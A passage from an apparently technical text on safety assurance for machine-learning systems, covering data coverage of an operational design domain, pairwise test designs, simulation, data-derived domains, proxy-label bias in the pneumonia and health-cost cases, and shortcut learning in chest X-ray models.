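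A plan based only on environmental conditions also misses some inputs that the model will receive. Ashmore and colleagues separate inputs caused by the surroundings from those caused by failures elsewhere in the system. A fly on the camera lens belongs to the operating domain, and a cracked lens belongs to the failure domain. A further set is inputs crafted by an attacker. To find the failure inputs, engineers examine the system's architecture to identify which faults could reach the model. Some faults cannot, for example because the system stops using a camera that has failed its self-test.

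To check coverage of the operating domain, Ashmore and colleagues suggest plotting how often each feature takes each value and searching for large empty boxes, which are combinations of parameter ranges that contain no records. If an input falls in the middle of such a box, the system should at least detect that it has no training data there. They still list how to measure completeness against the operating domain as an open problem. It is one of eleven open problems they identify in managing data, only one of which is about the learning process itself.

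### Data left over from other purposes

Many developers skip the plan and use existing data. Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, writes that the usual method in machine learning is to gather data from as many sources as possible, often data collected for another purpose. He cites ImageNet, a large database of labelled photographs, and The Pile, 800 gigabytes of text for training language models. This method does not ensure that the data cover the ODD well.

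The original purpose of such a collection determines what it leaves out. For example, the braking team might obtain an insurer's dashcam archive that keeps only the seconds around hard braking or a crash. The archive would contain many near misses, which test drives rarely yield, but few ordinary crossings. It would contain no crossings in which the driver should have braked but didn't, and avoided a crash only by luck. The labels may also record something different from what the developers need to know.

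Training data drawn from old records can lack needed information, but it can also include information that the system will not have in use. Ashmore and colleagues call this second problem *leakage*. For example, patient identifiers may take distinctive values for people already diagnosed with the condition the model is supposed to detect. A model that relies on the identifier will do well on held-back records from the same hospital and fail on new patients. An unexpectedly strong correlation between one variable and the answer is a warning sign, although detecting leakage reliably remains an open problem. Public datasets may also contain entries that someone planted to make a model misbehave on chosen inputs.

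Collecting data for the task avoids most of these problems. Records from the finished system in normal use would be relevant by definition, as Ashmore and colleagues observe, but developers need most of the data before that system exists. They can instead run controlled trials, with an experimental plan that justifies each choice of conditions.

### Counting combinations

Suppose the ODD has ten parameters and the developers divide each into five values, such as five kinds of weather and five bands of speed. There are then 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. A crew that staged one crossing every ten minutes, day and night, would need about 186 years to film them all.

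Developers can instead aim to cover every pair of values from different parameters, so that, for example, each kind of weather occurs at least once with each speed band. Ten parameters with five values each form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs of parameters. Each of those has 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of values, for a total of 1,125. A single record covers 45 of these value pairs, because it has one value for every parameter.

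Suppose weather, lighting and speed each have five values, numbered 0 to 4. The dataset has one filmed record for each combination of weather *i* and lighting *j*, and the speed band for that record is the remainder when *i* + *j* is divided by 5. These 25 records, out of 125 possible combinations, include each speed exactly once with each kind of weather and exactly once with each kind of lighting. With similar formulae, 25 records can cover every pair of values for six parameters. Ten parameters need more than 25 records, but a known design uses 50, with each pair occurring twice.

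Those 50 records cover every pair of values and about 0.0005 per cent of the full combinations. They also miss most combinations of three values. There are 120 ways to choose three parameters, each with 125 combinations of values, which makes 15,000 triples. Fifty records can contain at most 6,000 of them. The set may include snow at dusk, wheelchair users at dusk and wheelchair users in snow, but no wheelchair user in snow at dusk. If the detector fails only when all three occur together, such a set won't reveal the failure.

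A coverage figure is therefore meaningless without the list of conditions behind it and the number of conditions in each combination. It also leaves out any parameter missing from the ODD, since an unlisted parameter has no values to cover. Planners have to exclude combinations that the ODD rules out, such as high speed on snow, but a careless or hurried team could improve its score by also excluding combinations that are merely inconvenient. One record per pair is also weak evidence of how well a model will perform on that pair. A single picture of a child in fog is enough to count the pair as covered, but the model may perform differently when the child wears a different coat.

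Despite these limits, the count reveals gaps even in a large dataset. Suppose that wheelchair users and light snow each appear in one frame in a thousand, independently of each other. Then they appear together in one frame in a million, and a set of 200,000 independent frames has an 82 per cent chance of containing none that show both. The chance would be higher for real footage, because neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene.

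### Coverage against representativeness

In the 50-record design, each of the five kinds of weather makes up a fifth of the records, however rare it is on the road. This distorts any average calculated from the set.

Suppose a pedestrian detector is tested on equal numbers of day and night crossings, but the car will meet only a tenth of its pedestrians at night. The detector misses 1 per cent of pedestrians by day and 6 per cent at night. Its average miss rate is 3.5 per cent on the test set, but would be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.5 per cent on the road. Developers can calculate the road figure from the same test set by weighting each night crossing by 0.1/0.5 and each day crossing by 0.9/0.5.

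Dietterich proposes the same correction for simulated tests, with weights *P*(*s*)/*Q*(*s*), where *P* is the probability of a situation *s* in normal operation and *Q* is its probability under the deliberate sampling. In an example with a runway detection system, 57.2 per cent of the deliberately chosen samples fell in regions where the system fails. The weighted estimate of the failure probability was 0.58 per cent, close to the 0.6 per cent from random sampling. The correction works only if developers know *P*, and weighting cannot add a condition that they have no records of.

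Training on a deliberately uneven set can bias the detector, which is harder to undo. If half the training frames show a pedestrian but only one frame in fifty does on the road, the detector may report pedestrians too readily and cause unnecessary hard braking, one of the listed hazards. Ashmore and colleagues note that weighting the training examples, the obvious remedy, can be ineffective for deep networks after many rounds of training. It is safer to keep two test sets, one covering the rare conditions and one matching the operating distribution, and to report results on both.

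### Choosing what to record next

A data collection plan fixed in advance devotes as much effort to easy conditions as to hard ones. Dietterich proposes two ways to use the current model to guide further collection.

His scenario-based method begins with a sample of real records, a first trained model, and a simulator that the developers have checked against reality. They then fit a surrogate, a statistical model that takes little compute, to the results so far. The surrogate predicts how well the system will perform in any untried scenario and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. Using a scoring rule based on both, the developers choose the next batch of scenarios, generate training examples for them in the simulator, and retrain the system. They repeat this until their coverage of the range of situations, and of the hazardous ones in particular, reaches a target they set beforehand.

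AdvSim, a program Dietterich uses as an illustration, similarly searches for hazardous traffic. It takes a recorded drive, alters the acceleration and steering of one or more nearby vehicles, and simulates what the car's laser scanner would have measured. It then runs the complete driving system and scores the result for collisions, broken traffic rules and discomfort. After many attempts, it keeps the worst version. The altered scenes raised the number of collisions by 376 per cent. Retraining on the original data plus these scenes brought collisions down to 17.7 per cent of cases. That is still high, though the scenes are much harder than ordinary traffic. Dietterich leaves open what further rounds would achieve.

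His verification-based method looks for places between the records where the model behaves strangely. Take two neighbouring training examples, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and a model *f*. For a fraction *α* between 0 and 1, the method compares the model's output at the intermediate point with a straight line between its outputs at the ends:

| *f*(*αx*₁ + (1 − *α*)*x*₂) − [*αf*(*x*₁) + (1 − *α*)*f*(*x*₂)] |

The developers find the *α* that makes this difference largest, obtain the correct answer for that point, add it to the training set and retrain. They repeat this until they find no more failures. Suppose that a model rates the need to brake at 1.0 for a pedestrian 10 metres ahead and at 0.2 for one 30 metres ahead. The straight line between these ratings gives 0.6 at 20 metres. If the model gives 0.1 there, the developers would next film a pedestrian at that distance.

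Mixing two photographs does not produce a photograph of a real scene, so Dietterich would interpolate in his semantic space of driving situations. With many coordinates, each example needs about as many neighbours as there are parameters. He offers the method as a thesis proposal and warns that the existing mathematics for finding the largest difference may not scale.

A small difference does not prove that the model is correct. If the true answer changes between two records and the model's output varies smoothly across the change, the difference is small and nobody investigates. The method also raises false alarms, because the right answer need not lie on a straight line. For example, the need to brake changes abruptly at some distance, and the method will flag a correct model there. This error is less serious because it leads only to an unnecessary recording. The method finds erratic behaviour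 between known cases, but it cannot find a situation that differs from all of them in a way the coordinates omit.

### Filling gaps with simulated data

Simulation lets developers produce records of events that are too rare, expensive or dangerous to film. They can render a child running out in front of the car at any speed, in any weather, and the program that draws the child can also label its exact position with a bounding box. They can also alter existing photographs by adding snow or noise. Ashmore and colleagues mention generative networks, which learn from recorded examples of a class and produce new ones. Such a network can produce more variations of what is in the records, but it can't learn about wheelchair users from records that contain none.

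Simulated frames count towards coverage like any others, so they can easily inflate the figure. Rendered snow, for instance, may fall evenly through the picture, whereas real snow also sticks to the lens and hides the kerb. The rendered frames still fill the cell marked "light snow", even though a detector trained on them has had no examples of the real condition. Simulated people may also move in ways that real people do not, and a programming error can affect every frame. Ashmore and colleagues cite learned systems that simulation bugs have affected. They expect developers to supply evidence that the simulator represents the real world, and they consider how to show that synthetic data suit the intended domain rather than the quirks of one simulator an open problem.

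Dietterich accepts the condition, since his method starts by validating the simulator and he says AdvSim requires high-fidelity simulation of what the sensors record. But the fall in collisions after retraining with AdvSim occurred in simulation, as did the improvements from Bennaceur and colleagues' repairs. These results show that a model can learn to handle the simulator's version of a hazard, but they don't measure how much of the gain would carry over to real roads.

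Developers could measure that by training one model with the simulated snow and one without it, then comparing them on real snow that neither has seen. They need some real records for this, but fewer than for training. If a detector finds the pedestrian in all of 299 independent real crossings, its miss rate in those conditions is below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. A team with three snowy days might be able to film enough crossings for that test, but could not film enough for a training set.

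### Deriving the domain from the data

All these methods start from an ODD and check whether the data match it. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, instead calculate an ODD from existing records. Their method is meant for older systems and for environments too complex for experts to describe, where the relations between parameters are especially hard to write down. Christensen also worked on the table-based procedure with Werner and colleagues, who warned against relying on a dataset alone. Christensen and colleagues likewise present the new method as support for expert work.

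Each retained record becomes an anchor, a point in the space of parameters. Around it lies a zone of influence that fades with distance. For a condition **x**, the local affinity to anchor *i* is

*α*ᵢ(**x**) = exp(−*r*ᵢ²/2)

where *r*ᵢ is the distance from the anchor, measured in units of the zone's width along each parameter. The total affinity combines the local values from all *N* anchors:

*α*(**x**) = 1 − (1 − *α*₁(**x**)) × (1 − *α*₂(**x**)) × … × (1 − *α*_N(**x**))

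A condition one width from each of two anchors has a local affinity of 0.61 to each and a total affinity of about 0.85. At three widths from both, the total is about 0.02. The method sets the widths from the spacing of the data, giving an isolated record a narrower zone than one with many close neighbours. It first merges repeated records, keeping their counts separately, so the shape of the domain depends on which conditions occurred and not on how often.

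A condition belongs to the derived ODD if *α*(**x**) ≥ *ζ*. To set the threshold *ζ*, the developers hold back some records and decide what share of valid conditions may be wrongly excluded. With 999 held-back records and a tolerance of 10 per cent, *ζ* is the hundredth-lowest affinity among them. A future record from the same source then has at most a 10 per cent chance of falling outside the ODD. The guarantee does not limit the chance of including a condition that should be outside. To reduce that error, developers can supply examples of forbidden conditions, and the algorithm narrows nearby zones until the affinity at each example is below a set limit.

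Christensen and colleagues first tested the method on artificial domains whose true shape they knew. With 1,000 anchors and a threshold of 0.5, the overlap with a banana-shaped domain (the shared area divided by the combined area) was 0.775. The convex hull, the tightest outline without dents, scored 0.338 because it fills in the hollow side of the banana. Kernel density estimation, a standard statistical method, ranked points slightly better than the new method on all four two-dimensional shapes. The researchers claim an advantage in assurance because the same records always give the same domain, regardless of their order. In five dimensions, the region at the fixed threshold included 86 per cent of the points that should have been outside, so the calibrated threshold is essential.

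They then studied two simplified collision-avoidance systems for aircraft, one that advises pilots to climb or descend and one that advises them to turn. The datasets had 622,110 and 385,925 anchors. With the 10 per cent budget, over 99 per cent of the test points that each derived domain accepted lay inside the known ODD. But the derived domains contained only 59 per cent of the test points inside the known ODD for the climb-and-descend system, and 46 per cent for the other. Christensen and colleagues explain that large parts of the known ODDs contain no recorded states.

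The other aircraft's rate of climb was 0 feet per minute in every record of the climb-and-descend data. The calculation of widths fails for a variable with no spread, so the researchers dropped it, leaving four of the five dimensions. The derived ODD therefore assigns the same affinity to an encounter whether the other aircraft is level or climbing. An aircraft flying level 2,000 feet below poses no threat to one that holds its altitude, but if it is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, it will reach the same altitude in 40 seconds.

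The high score could not have revealed this, because the known ODD in the comparison leaves out the same variable. The paper does state the restriction, in a table of ranges taken from earlier research. But the calculated domain allows any value for a variable that is constant in the data. A simple fix would be for the developers to keep such a variable as a condition, here "0 feet per minute only", which would exclude every climbing intruder.

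One objection is that a domain of this kind shows only where someone collected data, and Christensen and colleagues largely concede this. The domain includes any dangerous conditions that occur in the records and excludes valid conditions missing from them. Whether the system is safe within the domain is a separate question. They prove that the calculated region approaches the true one as records accumulate, but only on the disputed assumption that the records come evenly from the whole of the true region.

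In another experiment, they removed all records with less than 300 feet of vertical separation and at most eight seconds to the closest approach. The convex hull wrongly included 55 per cent of the test points in this hole, the new method 4 per cent, and the new method with examples of forbidden conditions 0.6 per cent. The new method can therefore exclude holes in the data, but this hole covers the moments just before a possible collision, when pilots most need advice. If such encounters were missing because aircraft rarely come so close, the method would exclude them too, and the affinity would not show why they were missing.

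The objection is sound against treating the result as an ODD, because the result describes the data space and doesn't define the problem space. The objection is weaker against using the result as a description of the data. Developers who have also written an ODD independently can compare the two, and they still need records for the conditions that appear only in the written ODD.

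## When the recorded labels answer a different question

Even if the braking team has filled every gap in its data, including wheelchair users in snow at dusk, each frame still needs a label stating whether the car should brake. Labelling by hand is slow, and the test cars already logged when drivers braked, so the team uses "the driver braked" as its target. This proxy label is wrong whenever a driver overlooked someone or braked for a shadow.

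*Y* is the target that the developers intend, and *Z* is the one in their records. If braking was necessary in 500 of 10,000 crossings, and the drivers braked in 480 of those and in 120 where it was unnecessary, *Y* and *Z* differ in 140 crossings, or 1.4 per cent. A model that reproduces *Z* perfectly makes no errors on a test set with the same kind of label, but it fails to brake in 20 of the 500 crossings that required it. If those 20 all involve people in dark clothes at night, and the data contain 25 such crossings, the model misses 80 per cent of them.

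For any model output *f*, the error on *Y* lies between two limits:

P(*Z* ≠ *Y*) − P(*f* ≠ *Z*) ≤ P(*f* ≠ *Y*) ≤ P(*Z* ≠ *Y*) + P(*f* ≠ *Z*)

More data and better training reduce P(*f* ≠ *Z*), the only term that the usual statistical guarantees cover. As that term approaches zero, the error on *Y* approaches P(*Z* ≠ *Y*), which nobody can calculate from records that contain only *Z*. A model can do better than its labels if the drivers' lapses are random, because training tends to average them out, but it will learn any mistake that drivers make consistently.

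### Asthma and pneumonia

An outcome as definite as death can also be the wrong target if the records leave out what happened before it. In the mid-1990s, researchers from several institutions trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe that project and reanalyse one of its datasets. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up a weighted score for each patient. (AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor.)

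Another program in the project was less accurate but produced rules that people could read, including one that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. Caruana and colleagues explain that this pattern was in the data because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. A doctor who relied on the prediction and sent them home would have denied them the treatment that kept their death rate low.

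The doctor needs to know *Y*, whether the patient would die if sent home, but the records contain *Z*, whether the patient died after whatever care the hospital gave. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 per cent of asthmatic patients would die at home and 5 per cent die in intensive care, and that all of them went to intensive care. If 11 per cent of other patients died, a perfect model of *Z* would predict less than half the risk for asthmatics that it predicts for other patients. Sending 1,000 asthmatics home would lead to 200 deaths, compared with 50 in intensive care.

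The researchers chose logistic regression for use with patients. It had learned the same thing about asthma, but they could correct it by changing one weight. They also knew ways to repair the neural network, such as retraining it without asthmatic patients, but they rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned that might need repair.

The reanalysis suggests that they were right to worry. The dataset has 46 variables for each of 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died. Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of model on 9,847 of the patients and tested it on the rest. The model adds up a separate curve for each variable, plus a few terms for pairs, so a reader can inspect every part. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The asthma pattern reappeared, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk.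 Caruana and colleagues suspect that those patients, too, received earlier and more aggressive care. In the later *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana adds heart disease to the list and says that the 1990s network had probably learned such patterns too. Nobody noticed because the rule-learning program had produced no rules about them.

None of the 46 variables records treatment or a stay in intensive care, so the dataset can't confirm the explanation, and Caruana and colleagues state it without testing it. In the talk slides *Transparent ML*, Caruana (2017) gives another reason, that people with asthma often seek care sooner. A patient sent home would still benefit from having sought care early, but would lose the benefit of intensive care. The correct weight for asthma therefore depends on how much each reason contributes, and anyone who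 sets it by hand to zero or a positive number is relying on medical judgement.

Some of the inputs also reflect doctors' decisions. Heart rate is recorded as zero for 91 per cent of patients, which means staff did not measure it or assumed it was normal, and no recorded value lies between 40 and 120. The model predicts a lower risk for patients without a result for blood urea nitrogen, a kidney function test, presumably because doctors rarely order it for people who look well.

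A held-out test set cannot reveal any of this because its patients received the same care as the training patients. The asthma pattern therefore makes predictions on the test set more accurate, and correcting it would probably lower the AUC.

### Cost in place of need

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial product that US health systems used to select patients for a programme of extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The product calculated a risk score from a year of insurance claims, without using race. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme, and the hospital referred those above the 55th to their own doctors for consideration. The programme was for people with complex health needs (*Y*), but the developers had trained the algorithm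 to predict total medical spending in the following year (*Z*).

The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015 with their later costs and medical records. The scores predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. At equal scores, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

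The two results are compatible because the health system spent $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance. Obermeyer and colleagues list possible causes, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system and doctors' behaviour, but do not measure how much each contributed. To estimate the effect on the programme, they simulated replacing healthier White patients above the automatic threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

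They then trained three models of their own on two-thirds of the data, changing only the label, and tested them on the remaining third. The table shows what share of each outcome occurred among the 3 per cent of patients each model ranked highest, and how many of those patients were Black.

| Training label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
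|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A developer could defend any of the three by the usual measures of accuracy. The share of outcomes they capture differs by at most 4.4 percentage points, while the proportion of Black patients nearly doubles.

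Doctors made the final decision on enrolment but corrected little of the bias. Black patients were 19.2 per cent of those enrolled. Random selection at the same rates within each score band would have given 18.3 per cent, and choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions in each band would have given 26.9 per cent.

Cost was a reasonable choice of label. The programme was partly meant to save money, claims record spending precisely, and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients and confirmed the bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced this excess by 84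 per cent, to 7,758. This reduction comes from a trial on the manufacturer's data, and the paper describes improving the product itself as a goal for a future version.

Researchers have since used the case as a standard example of label bias. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses it to study how the choice of input variables matters when the label is a proxy. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents AEquity, a measure that developers can use to compare candidate labels. Among high-risk patients, the measure differed between Black and White patients by 0.47 when the label was total cost. When the label was chronic conditions, the difference was not statistically significant in this group, but it remained significant among patients at lower risk.

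### Records made for other purposes

Patient data exist mainly because hospitals need to bill, report and communicate. *From Data-Driven to Purpose-Driven Artificial Intelligence* (Anadria, Dobbe and colleagues, 2025) traces how this affects models later trained on these data. People enter the records only if they seek care. Clinicians then decide what to investigate, how to interpret the findings and what to write down. A diagnosis code may therefore be good enough for billing or informing a colleague without being a reliable measure of disease.

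One of their examples concerns EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. A specialist reads the recording and writes a letter about how strongly it suggests epilepsy. A neurologist, possibly at another hospital, makes the diagnosis and chooses the treatment, and may never report back. The specialist's hospital then has thousands of recordings paired with letters, but no record of which patients had epilepsy. Anadria and colleagues argue that a model whose only labels are these letters cannot outperform the people who wrote them. It might average out their occasional slips, but nobody could demonstrate the improvement, because a test against the letters would count every disagreement as an error. In *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) suggest asking whether any medical system's labels record a concrete outcome or a clinical opinion.

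Other records have labels for only some people. A blood test has a result only if a doctor ordered it, and a lender has repayment records only for applicants it approved. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists studies of this problem in medicine, child welfare, hiring, policing and finance. If developers count untested patients as healthy, their model partly learns to predict whom doctors test.

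Anadria and colleagues contrast "problem-shopping", in which developers explore a dataset to see what they could predict from it, with problem-solving, which starts from the task. In the pneumonia case, a developer who starts from the data finds a column recording deaths and 46 other columns from which to predict them. One who starts from the task sees that a doctor must choose between admitting a patient and treating them at home, and needs to know how patients fare under each choice. That requires data on how long patients had been ill, what treatment they received and what happened to those who went home. Listing these requirements before training a model would have exposed the missing treatment variable.

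Starting from the task is slower and may show that the available data cannot support the system. Anadria and colleagues want developers to compare the data they have with the data the task requires. They do not reject existing records, which are far larger than anything most teams could collect themselves. Their paper is a conceptual argument, and they leave testing the approach on real systems to future work.

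### Repairing the target

The easiest remedy is for experts to examine the target and what the model has learned from it. In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022) propose showing clinicians which inputs most influence the predictions, so they can judge whether those inputs make medical sense. Experts cannot check every label in a large dataset, so Jia and colleagues would direct them to the records that most affect the model. Developers can estimate a record's effect without retraining the model each time. Expert review can still miss problems. In the pneumonia project, people recognised the asthma rule as dangerous as soon as they could read it, but they missed similar patterns for chest pain and lung disease for about two decades.

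Experts can also measure how often a recorded label is wrong by reviewing patients' full notes, provided that the developers account for how they chose the patients. Suppose an algorithm searches 10,000 records for a disease and flags 500 patients, of whom 400 have it. Among the 9,500 others, 190 also have it. Reviewers check all 500 flagged patients and a random tenth of the others, where they find 19 cases. Each of those 19 cases represents ten, so the correct estimate is that the algorithm found 400 of 590 cases, or 68 per cent. If the developers pooled the reviewed patients without this weighting, they would get 400 of 419, or 95 per cent. In the simulations of *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026), ignoring such unequal checking also caused substantial bias, and accounting for the sampling design removed most of it. At ten minutes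 per patient, this review takes about 240 hours instead of nearly 1,700 for the full set, but reviewers cannot recover facts that nobody wrote in the notes.

Causal analysis estimates what would happen under each possible decision. For pneumonia, the developers would compare patients who were equally ill on arrival but received different care. They would need a record of the treatment and of everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome, and the data alone cannot show that this record is complete. If every asthmatic patient went to intensive care, the developers would also have no asthmatic patients who received different care to compare them with. Randomising care would solve both problems, but Caruana and colleagues point out that it is usually unethical.

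Care programmes like the one Obermeyer and colleagues studied provide some evidence for a causal target. Selecting the sickest patients assumes that they will benefit most. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* describes a prospective study that compared ranking patients by predicted benefit with ranking them by predicted risk. The patients were on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. Ranking by benefit led to meaningfully fewer acute care visits, although staff reached and engaged similar proportions of both groups. Ranking by benefit tended to select people at a turning point, such as a new diagnosis or a refused insurance claim, while ranking by risk selected people with several established illnesses. This was a cohort study, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the result.

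Developers can also collect the right label from the start, which is called prospective labelling. A hospital could record why it admitted each pneumonia patient and what care followed, and telephone the patients it sent home one month after their visit. The main drawback is the time this takes. If about 2 per cent of patients sent home die, the hospital needs around 750 of them to estimate that rate to within one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence. At five patients a week, that takes almost three years. The hospital would still learn nothing about how asthmatics fare at home if doctors rightly continued to admit them all. Anadria and colleagues recommend redesigning data collection around the intended task, including better records of outcomes, but give no measured comparison with models trained on existing records.

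### When a proxy is good enough

One could object that all these remedies replace one proxy with another. A count of chronic conditions includes only those a doctor has diagnosed, so it too depends on access to care. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that health has no single precise measure. If every label is a proxy, a system's use of one is no argument against it.

The objection is correct, but proxies differ in how far they depart from the target, and developers can often measure the departure that matters for a hazard. For the braking system, let 1 mean "brake" and 0 mean "do not brake". Then

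P(*f* = 0, *Y* = 1) ≤ P(*f* = 0, *Z* = 1) + P(*Z* = 0, *Y* = 1)

The left side is the probability that the model fails to brake when it should. The first term on the right comes from an ordinary test against the recorded labels. The second is the probability that braking was necessary and the driver did not brake. The team can estimate it by reconstructing the positions and speeds in a random sample of crossings and calculating whether the car would have hit the person without braking. If the driver failed to brake when necessary in none of 2,995 independent crossings, the probability is below 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. At the earlier example's rate of 20 overlooked people in 10,000 crossings, a sample of that size would contain about six.

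A safety case can rest on a proxy if this second term is small compared with the risk the case allows. An average over everyone is not enough, because cost and health are highly correlated overall, yet the damage in the Obermeyer study fell on one group. The reference measurement also must not share the proxy's weakness. Checking cost against diagnoses would miss people who rarely see a doctor, whereas examining a random sample of the insured population would include them. How much error is tolerable depends on the claim, and spending is an excellent label for a system that forecasts an insurer's budget, for example.

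The check also has to remain valid once the system is in use. Challen and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that predicts a poor prognosis for certain cancer patients, who then receive palliative instead of curative treatment. When these patients die, the recorded outcomes match the prediction, even if curative treatment could have saved some of them. To detect this error, the developers would need evidence of how similar patients fare with curative treatment.

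## What the trained model treats as its domain

Suppose the braking team has an ODD that its reviewers accept, frames from every condition in it, and correct labels. Training can still produce a detector whose model scope differs from the ODD. If 97 per cent of the recorded pedestrians are on the white stripes of a crossing, a detector that responds partly to the stripes can match nearly all the labels. Suppose it finds 99 per cent of the pedestrians on stripes but only 20 per cent of the others. It then finds almost 97 per cent of the pedestrians in held-back frames, but fewer than 60 per cent on a road where half the pedestrians cross elsewhere. The ODD covers both groups, because it lists paved urban roads and doesn't mention stripes.

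### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. In the paper's simplest example, a small network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, every star is at the top right or bottom left, and every moon is at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or position.

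New pictures with the same arrangement cannot show which rule the network has learned, because all three rules give the right answer. When the researchers moved the shapes, the network did no better than guessing, so it had learned position. People would judge by shape, but nothing in the training pictures marks shape as the intended rule. What a network learns also depends on its design. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, could not have taken this shortcut.

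Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found a similar problem in chest X-rays. They gathered 158,323 images from three US hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai and Indiana University. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2 per cent of the images from Mount Sinai, 1.2 per cent from NIH and 1.0 per cent from Indiana. They trained convolutional networks on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and kept the Indiana images for testing.

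The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from the same two hospitals, but 0.815 at Indiana. Its AUC was also lower on each training hospital separately, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH. To see how much of the 0.931 could come from recognising the hospital, the researchers ranked the patients by hospital alone, which gave an AUC of 0.861.

AUC is calculated by comparing pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without. If the test set has the same rates of pneumonia as the full collections, about 73 per cent of pairs consist of a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it. Sorting by hospital ranks all of these correctly. In another 25 per cent, both patients come from the same hospital, and each of these ties counts as half. The resulting AUC is about 0.86.

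A separate network could identify the hospital from more than 99.9 per cent of NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty.

Zech and colleagues then varied how strongly a patient's hospital predicted pneumonia. They assembled five cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5 per cent of patients overall but at different rates in the two hospitals.

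| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC at the training hospitals | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The network trained on equal rates had the lowest score at the training hospitals and the highest at Indiana. A team that chose its model by the usual held-out test would have picked the one that did worst at the new hospital.

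The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia. In the main experiment, the networks trained on a single hospital did not score significantly worse at Indiana than at their own hospital. The network trained on both hospitals had the highest AUC of the three at Indiana, so pooling may have helped there, though much less than the score of 0.931 suggested. Labelling also accounted for part of the difference in pneumonia rates, because Mount Sinai counted an image as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

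A model can learn shortcuts even when all its data comes from the hospital that will use it. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell inpatient X-rays from emergency-department ones without error, and the two groups had different rates of pneumonia. Testing at other hospitals can also miss shortcuts. Doctors everywhere treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a model that detects tubes may do well at every hospital but would fail in an emergency department, where new patients do not yet have one.

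Newer results suggest that a model's ranking of patients can stay accurate at a new hospital even when its decisions do not. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on NIH images and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. The convolutional network's average AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 on the findings shared with Stanford. It rose from 0.829 to 0.893 on those shared with Hanoi, perhaps because the Hanoi labels were more accurate.

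However, the software decides whether to report a finding by comparing the model's output with a threshold, and the researchers had set the thresholds on NIH images. At NIH, the convolutional network reported 42.4 per cent of cases of oedema (fluid in the lungs). At Stanford it reported 0.8 per cent, or one case in 121, although its AUC for oedema there was 0.83. The threshold was therefore wrong for Stanford's images. A shortcut need not be the cause, and developers can correct the threshold with a sample of local cases.

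*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a similar pattern across several public X-ray collections. Measures that depend on a threshold fell much more than AUC when a model was applied to another collection. The size of the fall depended more on the pair of collections than on the network's design.

### Underspecification

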